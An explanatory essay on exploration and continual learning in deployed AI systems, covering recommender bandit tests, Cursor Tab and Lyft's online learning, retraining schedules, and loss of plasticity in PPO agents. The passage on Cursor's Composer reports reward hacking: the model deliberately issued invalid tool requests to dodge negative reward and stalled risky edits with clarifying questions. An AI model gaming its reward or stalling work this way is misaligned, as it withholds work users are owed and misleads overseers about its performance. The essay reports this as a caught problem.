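In a six-week trial with 0.3% of traffic in each arm, the bandit increased positive interactions with new videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how recent the videos were. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. In a separate test that also divided the videos between arms, the number of videos passing 100 and 1,000 interactions in a week rose by 5.33% and 5.66%. These increases are at most about a tenth of those from the reserved slots, so the reserved-slot results reflect one generous way of exploring rather than exploration in general.

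The rise in satisfied users must have come mainly from what users in the exploring arm saw at the time. The six-week trial was an ordinary test in which both arms shared the same stock of videos, and 0.3% of traffic is too little to enlarge that stock or improve the model much. Su and colleagues suggest that users found new interests and simply liked fresh videos. If so, the greedy recommender had been giving too little weight to variety and freshness, and its developers could have fixed some of that by improving its predictions.

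Pinterest's experience supports this. The company corrected its models' bias against new content, for example by randomly hiding past popularity during training so that the models relied more on the content itself. On one of its main products, better inputs to the ranking model raised engagement with little-seen content by 18.5%. A bonus for items with few views added 3.1%, and a neural linear bandit added another 5.3%. Gudmundsson and colleagues conclude that better predictions reduce the need for deliberate exploration, although the models still need a source of data on new content.

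### Mixed results elsewhere

Meta tested a different form of Thompson sampling, from Jeon and colleagues, on Facebook Reels for five days, with about 12 million users in each group. It gave little-seen videos 17% more exposure than a greedy version did, and users were more likely to like those videos and watch them to the end. The test covered only videos with fewer than 10,000 views, so it doesn't show whether users were happier overall.

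*Breaking the Loop* (2026) compared several methods in live tests on YouTube Music. Adding a bonus to items that the model was unsure about produced the largest increases in engagement with new releases, without reducing engagement on the home page. A second method used the same uncertainty estimates to give those items more weight in training. It also raised engagement on the day of release, but engagement on the home page fell.

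Such a loss usually wouldn't turn into a gain if the company waited, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a gathering of 26 specialists, most of them from online platforms. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The paper also lists exceptions. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. But most of this evidence comes from tests with a shared stock, so it can't rule out benefits that reach both arms.

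Sigerson and colleagues also report that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. At that rate, Google's four-week and six-week tests probably ended well before the effects levelled off.

Google's usual recommender may also have explored a little by accident. Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *RIE-Greedy*, studied greedy systems that retrain repeatedly, with a random sample of the data determining when each round of training stops. This randomness changes the scores slightly, so the top-scoring option varies, most of all when the evidence is weak. In simulations based on business data, these systems performed well against methods that explore deliberately. The researchers used simpler models than Google's and didn't test a live recommender, but if something similar happens on video platforms, comparisons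 with a "greedy" arm understate the value of exploration.

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies studying their own products. Google's researchers designed the exploring recommender, ran the tests and judged the result by the company's own predictions of user satisfaction. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, and companies have more reason to publish a success than a failure.

### Somebody else can explore

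*OptiCover* (2026) reports a result that counts against exploration. In an 18-day Airbnb test of ways to choose each listing's cover photo, a greedy model's choices attracted more clicks than those of Thompson sampling. The greedy model stayed ahead throughout, though its lead halved. The comparison was uneven because the greedy model used the image itself, while Thompson sampling used only click counts, updated once a day. More importantly, the greedy model did well without exploring partly because its five weeks of training data already included exploration, with Airbnb showing a randomly chosen photo one time in ten.

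Su and colleagues tested this division of labour. They kept separate records from a greedy recommender and from one that used Thompson sampling, then trained one model on each set. Both models then served users greedily from the same pool of videos, so they differed only in their training data. The model trained on the exploring recommender's records was less uncertain in its predictions and satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months. The users who benefited received no exploratory recommendations themselves, since those had gone to a different group.

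## Cursor Tab and Lyft: products that keep learning after release

Every recommender in Google's tests kept learning from new viewing records, so those tests couldn't show what an agent loses when its weights stop changing. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their claim covers agents that can't find the best possible policy with the capacity, time and data they have, and that still receive a reward signal measuring their performance after release. A program that has solved checkers doesn't qualify, because more learning can't improve it. A vacuum robot whose owners rarely give feedback may not qualify either, because it has little to learn from.

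### What it means never to stop learning

The argument relies on the definition in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), which describes every agent as if it were searching through a set of policies and switching between them as it gains experience. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is one policy, and the training algorithm does the switching. An agent stops learning when it settles on one policy for good. A problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if the best available agents never settle on one.

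The coin game can be either kind of problem, depending on q. Suppose the set contains two policies, "always toss coin 1" and "always toss coin 2". When q is 0.001, the best agent switches between them forever. When q is 0.3, the best agent stays with coin 1 even though coin 2 is replaced far more often, so rapid change alone doesn't require endless learning.

The answer also depends on which policies are in the set. "Toss coin 2 again 128 steps after each failure" is a single policy. If the set includes that policy, the best agent can adopt it at the start and never switch, while behaving as before. Abel and colleagues accept this, and prove that infinitely many such descriptions fit any agent. A model with fixed weights that adapts using its memory may therefore count as a continual learner under one description but not another. So we can't conclude from the definition alone that a deployed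 agent's weights have to keep changing.

Behdin and colleagues connect the definition to real products with the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024. It holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Amii, the Canadian institute where Behdin and her co-authors work, adds in a summary of an earlier talk by Javed that such an agent couldn't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Suppose the hospital robot has room in memory for a detailed map of only one wing. Even if the hospital never changes, the robot does better if it replaces the map whenever it moves to another wing. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) makes the point more generally, arguing that a world with fixed laws looks unpredictably changeable to an agent too small to represent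 it.

Being small isn't quite enough to make continued learning useful, though. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) prove that if new observations always contain information about the future that the agent lacks, an agent that stops learning makes errors because it fails to absorb that information. But an agent with a full memory has to drop something old to store something new, and they point out that it gains nothing from the exchange if everything in its history is equally informative about the future. They think real environments aren't like that, which is plausible for a robot moving between wings.

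*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival view, the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that larger models tend to converge on the same representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in enough varied simulations should work in the real world without further learning. The big world hypothesis predicts that this will keep failing, because the world becomes more complex as computers allow larger simulations.

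Behdin and colleagues list four ways in which a deployed agent's situation changes:

- The agent's own actions alter what it will meet later, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons or worn machinery.
- The goal changes, for example because of a new regulation.
- The agent meets situations that its training didn't cover.

All of these can make a fixed policy worse. To keep up, the agent must also explore only when the change doesn't show up in its usual experience.

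### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues ran a small simulation to show what an agent loses when its policy stops changing. The agent applies a twisting force, or torque, to a hinged rod and earns more reward the closer the rod is to standing upright and still. In the version they call Rusting Pendulum, friction at the hinge grows faster and faster, so torques that used to raise the rod become too weak.

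One agent kept learning during a single run of 250,000 steps. The other used fixed copies of the first agent's policy, saved every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the learning agent with ordinary friction, but with rust the copies got worse while the learning agent stayed near the best possible performance. The trend was the same across 30 runs.

This is clean evidence that weight updates matter when conditions drift. It reveals little about exploration, because the rust affects every swing, so the agent can't avoid encountering it. The agent may have to try unfamiliar torques to find ones that still work, but the experimenters didn't vary how much it explored. They also didn't vary the interval between copies, and a shorter one would presumably have narrowed the gap.

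### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit. When the model is confident enough, the editor suggests the edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company's own account by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Bad suggestions distract programmers, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

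The company trains it on what users do. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also takes into account the length of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

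Cursor Tab learns by a policy-gradient method, which lets the model act partly at random, then makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low one less likely. In symbols, the change in the weights follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where J is the average reward, R is the reward for one action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s.

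A case with two actions shows why the method needs randomness. Suppose that in some kind of situation the model shows its suggestion with probability x and otherwise shows nothing. If the network sets x through a standard S-shaped (logistic) function of an internal score, the rate at which average reward rises with that score is

$$x(1-x)(p-0.25)$$

Suppose a new version of a programming library makes the model's suggestions in this situation much more useful, so that p is 0.65. If x is 0.5, the rate is 0.1. If x is 0.01, the rate is about 0.004, so learning is roughly 25 times slower. At x = 0, the rate is zero because the editor never shows the suggestion and nobody can accept it, so the model is stuck like the greedy agent with coin 2.

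The rate is also zero at x = 1. The greedy robot keeps an estimate for each corridor and can lower it after a slow trip. A policy-gradient model that always shows its suggestion receives every rejection but has no other action to compare with, so in this simple case the rejections don't change the score. The network's behaviour can still change through what it learns in similar situations, because they share weights. With so many requests, even a little randomness produces feedback in rare situations. A situation that makes up one request in 10,000 comes up about 3,300 times in two hours, so even at x = 0.01 about 33 users see the suggestion.

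The method also needs fresh data because its formula averages over actions chosen by the current policy, and after an update the old records come from a different policy. Cursor therefore releases the new version, collects users' responses and trains again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. As Behdin and colleagues acknowledge, that pace is partly a requirement of the learning method, so it isn't evidence that programmers' needs change every two hours.

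The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would still accept about 30 of the 79 that the new model made for the same requests, but rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The model improved mainly by withholding suggestions that users didn't want.

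Behdin and colleagues cite the result as an example of the benefit of agents that never stop learning. But Jackson and colleagues compared a new model with an old one, which doesn't show how quickly the new model would get worse if the company stopped updating it. Their account also doesn't separate the effect of randomness from the effects of a new reward or more data.

Cursor's rival GitHub has made similar gains by releasing a new model. *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and faster responses for a new version of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub also warns that optimising for acceptance alone can favour many short, simple suggestions. For another Copilot feature, it used reinforcement learning with an automated grader, which can partly replace live feedback.

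### Lyft's driver matching

Lyft has to decide which driver should pick up which rider. Sending the nearest driver ignores where the trip will leave that driver. In early 2020, as the pandemic upset the demand for rides and the supply of drivers, the company began work on a system that would account for the later effects of each match and adapt as conditions changed. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

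The system estimates V(s), how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Suppose this is $60 for a driver in one district. One available trip pays $20 and ends where V is $70. Another pays $25 and ends where V is $40. Leaving aside cancellations and the discount for time, the first trip is worth 20 + 70 − 60 = $30 and the second 25 + 40 − 60 = $5, so the trip with the lower fare is the better match. Every few seconds, the system chooses the set of matches between waiting riders and available drivers that has the highest total value.

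It then uses the outcomes to correct its estimates:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d} V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here r is the fare, s′ is where and when the trip ends, d is how long the trip takes, γ discounts later earnings, and α controls the size of each correction. With α at 0.1, the first trip above raises the estimate for the district from $60 to $63. A driver who waits without a passenger earns no fare, so the estimate for that place falls. When demand in Miami rose on New Year's Eve and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above the previous week's, then fell over the following days.

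Lyft couldn't test this by giving half of its users the new system, because better-placed drivers would also have helped the other half, much as discoveries in Google's exploring arm could leak into the usual one. Lyft instead used switchback tests, which turn the new system on and off for an entire region at a time. In the simplest version, a randomly chosen system runs for one hour, the other runs for the next, and a second week reverses the schedule so that each system gets the same hours of the week. Drivers took two to three hours to settle into a new pattern after a switch, so Lyft needed blocks of more than four hours and threw out data from around each switch. The blocks were still too short to capture slower effects, such as drivers deciding to work more.

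Compared with Lyft's earlier, short-sighted matching, the new system cut the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver by 13% and the share that riders cancelled by 3%. The share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate that the system added over $30 million a year in revenue, and introduced it everywhere in 2021.

Azagirre and colleagues don't describe any exploratory matches. The system always chooses the matches it currently estimates to be best, which makes it a greedy agent that keeps learning. This works partly because riders choose the destinations, so drivers end up all over the city even if the system's estimates favor certain areas. For combinations of place and time that drivers rarely reach, the system draws on estimates for related places and times.

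### Separating foresight from updating

The $30 million doesn't measure the value of continual learning either, because the new system differed from the old one in two ways. It accounted for the future, and it updated its estimates live. A system that accounted for the future using fixed estimates would have earned some of the same money.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to separating the two effects. The researchers worked for the ride-hailing company DiDi and used its data to simulate three cities. One method learned values from historical records and then kept them fixed, while two others updated their values during the day. The table gives the increase in drivers' total income over a method that only minimised pickup distances.

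| Method | City I | City II | City III | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 2.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Earlier method with live updates | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| New method with live updates | 4.3% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

On average, looking ahead with fixed values achieved more than three quarters of the best method's gain. The methods also differed in other ways, so the rest of the gain isn't a precise measure of what updating adds. The simulation covered only three days, which gave the fixed values little time to become outdated. Live learning also had an early disadvantage, because the new method started with values of zero and had few trips to learn from in the morning.

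The new DiDi method did explore in one small way. It ignored matches whose chance of ending in a completed trip fell below a cutoff, and it treated choosing that cutoff as a bandit problem, trying different values and giving more weight to recent results. The simulation doesn't show how much this contributed. In later tests with real drivers, the method raised income by 2.0% and 1.3% in two large cities but lowered it by 0.7% in a small one, where drivers and riders may be so sparse that simple matching does well.

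These products are therefore much better evidence for updating than for exploring. Cursor Tab needs some randomness to learn at all, but the company hasn't published a comparison of different amounts. Lyft's gain required no exploratory matches. None of the accounts describes a curiosity reward, so a developer who removed only that reward could have built all these systems.

### Is regular retraining enough?

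Uber matches drivers with riders using a system that accounts for future effects but is retrained only weekly. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports that Uber uses the system in over 400 cities, and that it raised driver earnings by 0.52% and cut rider cancellations by 2.2% in switchback tests. Lyft cut cancellations by 3%, but the companies started from different systems in different markets, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of live learning. Uber tracks the model's accuracy in real time and gives its estimates less weight in matching when accuracy falls. The company is also looking into live updates.

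Behdin and colleagues describe performance under train-then-fix as a sawtooth, which declines until somebody retrains the agent, then jumps back up. If the decline is steady, the average loss is half of the loss just before retraining. The cost of waiting is then easy to compare with the cost of retraining. Suppose performance falls by an amount d each day and one retraining costs C, measured in the same units as a day of lost performance. Retraining every T days costs dT/2 + C/T per day on average, which is lowest at

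$$T = \sqrt{2C/d}$$

If retraining becomes four times cheaper, the best interval halves. As retraining gets very cheap, train-then-fix becomes hard to distinguish from continual learning.

Behdin and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that retraining is a form of learning and that the two approaches differ in what triggers an update. But they object that when people decide when and how to retrain, the agent's learning can't go beyond what those people know, whereas an agent could find a good time and direction for an update itself. This might matter on another planet, where nobody knows in advance what has changed. However, their two main product examples support frequent updates but don't show an advantage from letting the agent decide. Cursor's engineers built the release cycle, and Tab's weights stay fixed between releases. Lyft's engineers chose the update formula and applied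 it at every matching round.

Their advice to developers is more moderate than their thesis. They suggest asking whether periodic retraining is "costly, slow, or insufficient", which implies that some developers can answer no and keep retraining periodically. Continual updating can also cause problems, since a network may lose plasticity as it trains.

Even frequent retraining can't teach a greedy agent much about the options it rarely chooses, because its records contain little about them. Somebody else has to explore those options, as Airbnb did with its random cover photos.

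### Are fixed policies safer?

A developer can test a fixed policy at length before release, and the policy won't change afterwards. Behdin and colleagues argue that the world will still change, so a fixed policy either becomes unsafe or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. They add that continual learning might help an agent adapt to new safety rules, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learning goes wrong.

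This argument works against a developer who tests a policy once and then forgets about it. It is much weaker against one who retrains regularly and tests every version, because human intervention is also a chance to catch mistakes. Lyft's engineers had similar concerns. They decided against using a neural network to estimate drivers' values because it wasn't transparent enough for such a critical part of the business, and they admit that people find it hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself.

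*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two problems that arose when Cursor later used live feedback to train Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for users. Training originally discarded any example with an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the negative reward. It then learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, the rate of edits would have fallen sharply. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the training.

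The company argues that this kind of cheating is easier to spot with real users than in a simulation, where a cheating model just gets a higher score. That is a fair argument for live feedback as a source of information. But a fixed model can't pick up a new habit through weight updates after it has passed its tests. Composer's process keeps some of that protection. Engineers evaluate each new version before release, which is possible only because its weights stay fixed during testing. Cursor is in effect practising train-then-fix on a cycle of about five hours, and that is a better model of safe updating than an agent that controls its own updates.

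### Language models between releases

Most providers of large language models update them more slowly, training on a fixed body of data and releasing a new model every few months (Behdin et al., 2026). Between releases, a model with fixed weights can still use a search tool to get current facts, such as today's exchange rate, and read notes from earlier conversations. Together, search and notes make up for much of the knowledge that would otherwise be outdated.

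However, search helps only when the model uses it. A model that wrongly believes a software function still exists may write code that calls it without checking. Planned inquiry could fix this if the model has learned to suspect that its knowledge is out of date. An error message can also prompt a search, but a better function released since training causes no error, so the model may never find it.

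Behdin and colleagues grant that a model can, in principle, count as a continual learner if it adapts to what is in its context. They consider it an open question whether a model with a limited context can explore well and work out which of its past actions led to a later result. They also doubt that any amount of training before release can prepare a model for everything it will meet over a long deployment.

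Cursor's results suggest that live updates can improve even a model that already uses tools. In live comparisons on Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company thinks the main advantage is learning from real users, who are harder to simulate than the computers they work on. It still trains models before release, and it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

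The company also wants to adapt Composer to particular organisations and to learn from longer tasks. Users now usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. When an agent works in the background for several hours, Cursor expects fewer responses, though each will be about a complete piece of work.

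## A simulated walker on changing ground: exploration and loss of plasticity

A product that keeps learning after release, as Cursor Tab does, needs a network that can still learn, but many networks get worse at learning the longer they train. A network with this problem, called loss of plasticity, learns new tasks slowly or badly, often worse than a new network with random weights would. This is different from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

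Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed the problem with photographs. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then trained the same network on thousands of equally difficult pairs, one pair at a time. On early pairs it classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th pair it did little better than a linear network, the simplest kind, and with some settings it did worse. This network had no actions to choose, so a lack of exploration can't have caused its decline. But for agents that do act, recent experiments trace much of the problem to how random their actions are.

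### The Slippery Ant

The best-known test of plasticity in reinforcement learning is the Slippery Ant, a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints. At every time step, the agent sets the torque at each joint. It earns reward for moving forward and loses some for using large torques. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Every 2 million steps, the experimenters randomly reset the friction between the feet and the ground to a value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the agent has to learn to walk again.

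Dohare and colleagues trained the ant with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method like Cursor Tab's. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the result was than what the agent usually gets from that situation, and raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly. Once the probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction, PPO stops pushing it further.

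Standard PPO walked well until the first change of friction and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. An agent's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from, so it can lose plasticity on ground that never changes. Most of the network's units had become dormant, and its weights had grown steadily.

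Two remedies worked: L2 regularization and continual backpropagation. L2 regularization penalizes large weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. Continual backpropagation replaces a few little-used units with new ones during training. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps, and replaces the lowest-scoring one. The new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. In the ant's network, which has 256 units per layer, the algorithm replaced about one unit per layer every 40 updates.

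The ant kept adapting to new ground with the weight penalty, either alone or combined with continual backpropagation. The combination did best overall. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier preprint from the same group, also found that continual backpropagation did best on the ant, but that it didn't fully preserve plasticity.

These results suggest that a network gradually loses its ability to learn and needs a supply of new random units. But Dohare and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, it is hard to separate an algorithm's ability to learn from its ability to collect informative data. If the simulated ant always moves its legs in nearly the same way, even a network that can still learn well has little to learn from.

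### How a narrow policy makes learning unstable

PPO agents that control joints usually have a Gaussian policy. The network outputs a mean torque μ for each joint, and the agent draws the actual torque from a bell curve centred on μ with standard deviation σ, the policy spread. In the ant, σ starts at 1, and the algorithm adjusts it along with the network's weights.

Once the ant has a decent gait, the algorithm shrinks the noise because less noise brings more reward. The reward subtracts half the sum of the squared torques, so noise in the eight joints lowers it by an average of 4σ² per step. At σ = 0.5, that is 1 point per step, or 1,000 points over a full episode, when a good walker scores about 4,000. Noise also makes the ant stumble. Nothing in the standard set-up offsets this incentive to reduce noise.

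Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this shrinking σ causes much of the ant's trouble. Their argument starts from the formula for a bell curve. For one joint, the logarithm of the probability of torque a is

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\sigma + \text{constant}$$

To learn, PPO computes the rate at which this quantity changes with μ, which is (a − μ)/σ². A typical torque is about σ away from μ, so the rate is typically about 1/σ. The gradient PPO uses to update the weights therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/σ.

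The second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes, is −1/σ². It determines the sharpness of the loss, the function that training minimises. When the loss is sharp, a step that would have improved the policy on a flatter loss can overshoot and make the policy worse. For plain gradient descent, the largest stable step is 2 divided by the sharpness. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become at least 10 times as large and the loss at least 100 times as sharp, so the largest stable step becomes at least 100 times smaller.

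Suppose an update moves μ by 0.1, towards a torque one standard deviation away. If σ is 1, that torque becomes about 10% more likely. If σ is 0.1, it becomes about 65% more likely, far beyond PPO's 20% limit. The limit doesn't prevent this because it only stops the algorithm from pushing further and can't undo a step that has gone too far.

The ant's training program uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so slow growth in the gradients has little effect on step size. With the usual settings, however, Adam's estimate of gradient size lags behind a sudden increase, which makes the step too large. Dohare and colleagues tuned Adam to remove this lag, which delayed the ant's collapse but didn't prevent it. This fits the theory, because smaller steps don't make the loss any less sharp.

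These results hold only if certain averages stay finite and don't approach zero as σ shrinks. Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm and found that the averages for the gradient result met these conditions. They knew of no efficient way to check the corresponding averages for the sharpness result. They also proved that, as σ shrinks, the number of sharp directions is at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size. For their arm, that limit is about 172,000, which rules nothing out because the policy network has fewer than 7,000 weights.

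The experimenters also used the arm to test directly whether σ drives gradient size and sharpness. Every 500 rounds of training, they reset σ to 1, let it shrink again, and measured both. Over 30 runs, gradient size grew as 1/σ^1.24 and sharpness as 1/σ^2.20, in line with the predicted minimum exponents of 1 and 2. Because the resets changed σ suddenly and left the network's other weights alone, this is good evidence that σ drives both quantities. Something else also contributes, because at the same σ, the fitted sharpness was about nine times as high in the last cycle as in the first, and the resets did not stop that rise.

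Large gradients and a sharp loss are also only indirect signs of lost plasticity, among many that researchers have proposed. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that only a tiny fraction of units stayed active in agents that learned a series of Atari games. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) offers a rival explanation and tests it on the Slippery Ant. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that two popular measures of a network's internal diversity can be nearly perfect in a network that can't make progress on a new task. To show that σ matters for learning, an experimenter has to change σ and see whether the agent learns better.

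### Copying σ from one agent to another

Grieco and colleagues repeated the Slippery Ant experiment with 100 runs and recorded σ, which the 2024 paper hadn't reported. σ collapsed along with the reward in standard PPO and stayed much higher in the agents that kept walking. One likely reason is that programs often store the logarithm of σ as a trainable number, so a penalty that pulls all trainable numbers towards zero would pull σ towards 1.

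They next trained a standard PPO agent, without the weight penalty, but forced its σ to follow the same path as in the penalised agent. In another test, they let σ shrink as it does in standard PPO but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², based on the sharpness result.

| Training method | Result on the Slippery Ant |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | Collapsed after about 4 million steps |
| PPO with tuned Adam | Collapsed later |
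| Tuned Adam and weight penalty | Kept adapting, with rewards of about 4,000 |
| Standard PPO with σ copied from the penalised agent | Matched the penalised agent |
| Standard PPO with its usual σ and a falling learning rate | Didn't collapse, but stalled slightly above 2,000 |
| Tuned Adam, weaker weight penalty and continual backpropagation | Kept adapting, but its final policy earned 20% less than the penalised agent's when run without noise |

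The strongest evidence in the paper comes from copying σ. With the copied σ, standard PPO got all of the benefit of the weight penalty, even though its weights were free to grow.

The result for continual backpropagation reverses the 2024 ranking. Dohare and colleagues left noise in the agents' actions when comparing them. Since noise reduces reward, an agent with a smaller σ can score higher even if its preferred torques are worse. Grieco and colleagues removed the noise before comparing the final policies, as developers often do before deployment. However, the agent with continual backpropagation also had a weight penalty a tenth as strong, so replacing units may not have caused the 20% loss.

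The falling learning rate kept steps small enough that the sharp loss didn't wreck the policy, but the ant still couldn't adapt well to new ground. With little noise, it may never have tried the movements that the new ground required, or it may have learned too slowly, since at σ = 0.1 its learning rate would have been a hundredth of the original. In PPO, σ affects both how varied the agent's experience is and how sharp the loss is, and these tests don't fully separate the two effects. The benefit of a larger σ may therefore come partly from smoother training rather than from anything the agent discovers.

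Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why the existing remedies work. That conclusion is too strong for experiments with one algorithm and one kind of policy. It also can't apply to the photograph test, where the same remedies helped a network that had no σ.

### A robot arm with a locked joint

The same researchers tested whether restoring σ helps a trained agent learn something new. They trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move its hand to a target position and orientation. Then they locked its base joint, so that it had to reach the targets differently, and trained it for another 500 rounds. One group of agents started this second stage with σ reset to 1. The others kept their narrow σ and received an entropy bonus of zero, 0.001 or 0.01. Unlike a curiosity reward, an entropy bonus rewards random actions whether or not the agent learns anything from them.

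In 30 simulated runs, the agents with the reset σ learned much faster and had solved the new task after 100 rounds. The experimenters then took the policy with the median reward at that point from each method and tested it on a real arm with 50 targets. A perfect reach would score 0.1. The policy trained after a reset averaged 0.045, while the other three scored between −0.009 and −0.013.

The difference on the real arm is much too large to be due to the choice of targets. But each method had only one policy on the arm, so testing on 50 targets doesn't measure how much the result depends on which policy the experimenters picked. The 30 simulated runs are the evidence that the method works in general, and the real arm confirms that the gain carries over to hardware.

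Resetting σ alone to a large value was enough for the arm to start learning well, which suggests that the narrow policy produced by a small σ had not permanently harmed its network. But the arm's earlier training had included regular resets of σ, so its network may have been in better condition than that of an ant whose policy had been narrow for millions of steps. None of these experiments tested whether resetting σ would get a collapsed ant learning again.

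### Narrow training and fixed weights

The ant and arm experiments support the claim that narrowing exploration during training makes later learning worse, at least for PPO with Gaussian policies. They don't show that an agent loses plasticity if it stops exploring once its weights are fixed. That can't happen, because the network doesn't change, so if training resumes a year later, it will be exactly as plastic as it was at release.

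A developer can therefore train with plenty of noise, remove it at release and lose no plasticity. Grieco and colleagues did this with the real arm. The risk is to an agent that keeps updating a neural network after release while its actions become less varied. Its developer could reduce the risk by setting a minimum for σ, which doesn't require a curiosity reward. None of the ant or arm experiments included such a reward, so they don't directly test the effect of removing one.

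Fixing an agent's weights can also make it fail, but this is a separate problem from loss of plasticity. Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026), in *The Cell Must Go On*, trained PPO agents in AgarCL, a version of the online game Agar.io in which each player is a cell that grows by eating food and smaller cells. The game never restarts, and as a cell grows, it moves more slowly and sees more of the arena. When the researchers fixed the weights of agents trained for 32 or 48 million steps, the agents did well at first and then collapsed. With four computer-controlled opponents instead of eight, fixed agents didn't deteriorate. The agents that collapsed did so because their policies no longer suited the situations they met, and an agent with perfect plasticity would have failed in the same way if its developers had stopped updating its weights.

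### Other noise can speed up the loss

If randomness protected plasticity in general, any noise should help. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They added random errors to what simulated robots observed, or to the actions the robots carried out, on three walking and running tasks. They also measured plasticity directly. At intervals during training, they gave the network a set of small random changes to make to its own outputs and calculated

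$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

where L is the network's error on these changes before and after a fixed number of practice steps. A value of 1 means that the network learned the changes perfectly, and 0 means that it learned nothing.

When a four-legged robot learned to run, more noise in its observations made severe loss of plasticity more common. Most training runs that failed to beat random behaviour had suffered this loss. The trend was weaker for a humanoid. On an easier task with a two-legged walker, noisier observations left the networks more plastic. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept the walker from settling too early on a simple way of moving. Noise in the actions had similar effects, but only at the highest level they tried.

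Unlike the noise set by σ, this noise is hidden from the agent. PPO normally records the torque drawn from the agent's bell curve and learns from the result of that torque. When an experimenter secretly alters the action, PPO attributes the result to the recorded torque, which was not the one applied. The added noise also isn't part of the policy's formula, so it doesn't make the loss less sharp. Outside noise can therefore make an agent lose plasticity faster even if the agent benefits from noise it generates itself.

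But the study weakens the idea that varied actions are enough to preserve plasticity. Its agents learned with SAC (soft actor-critic), a method that already rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, and many still lost plasticity. The study measured the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, while Grieco and colleagues' theory is about the policy. In the worst case, the critic's predictions grew out of control, and Bordne and Biedenkapp think preventing this matters more than preventing the gradual loss of plasticity.

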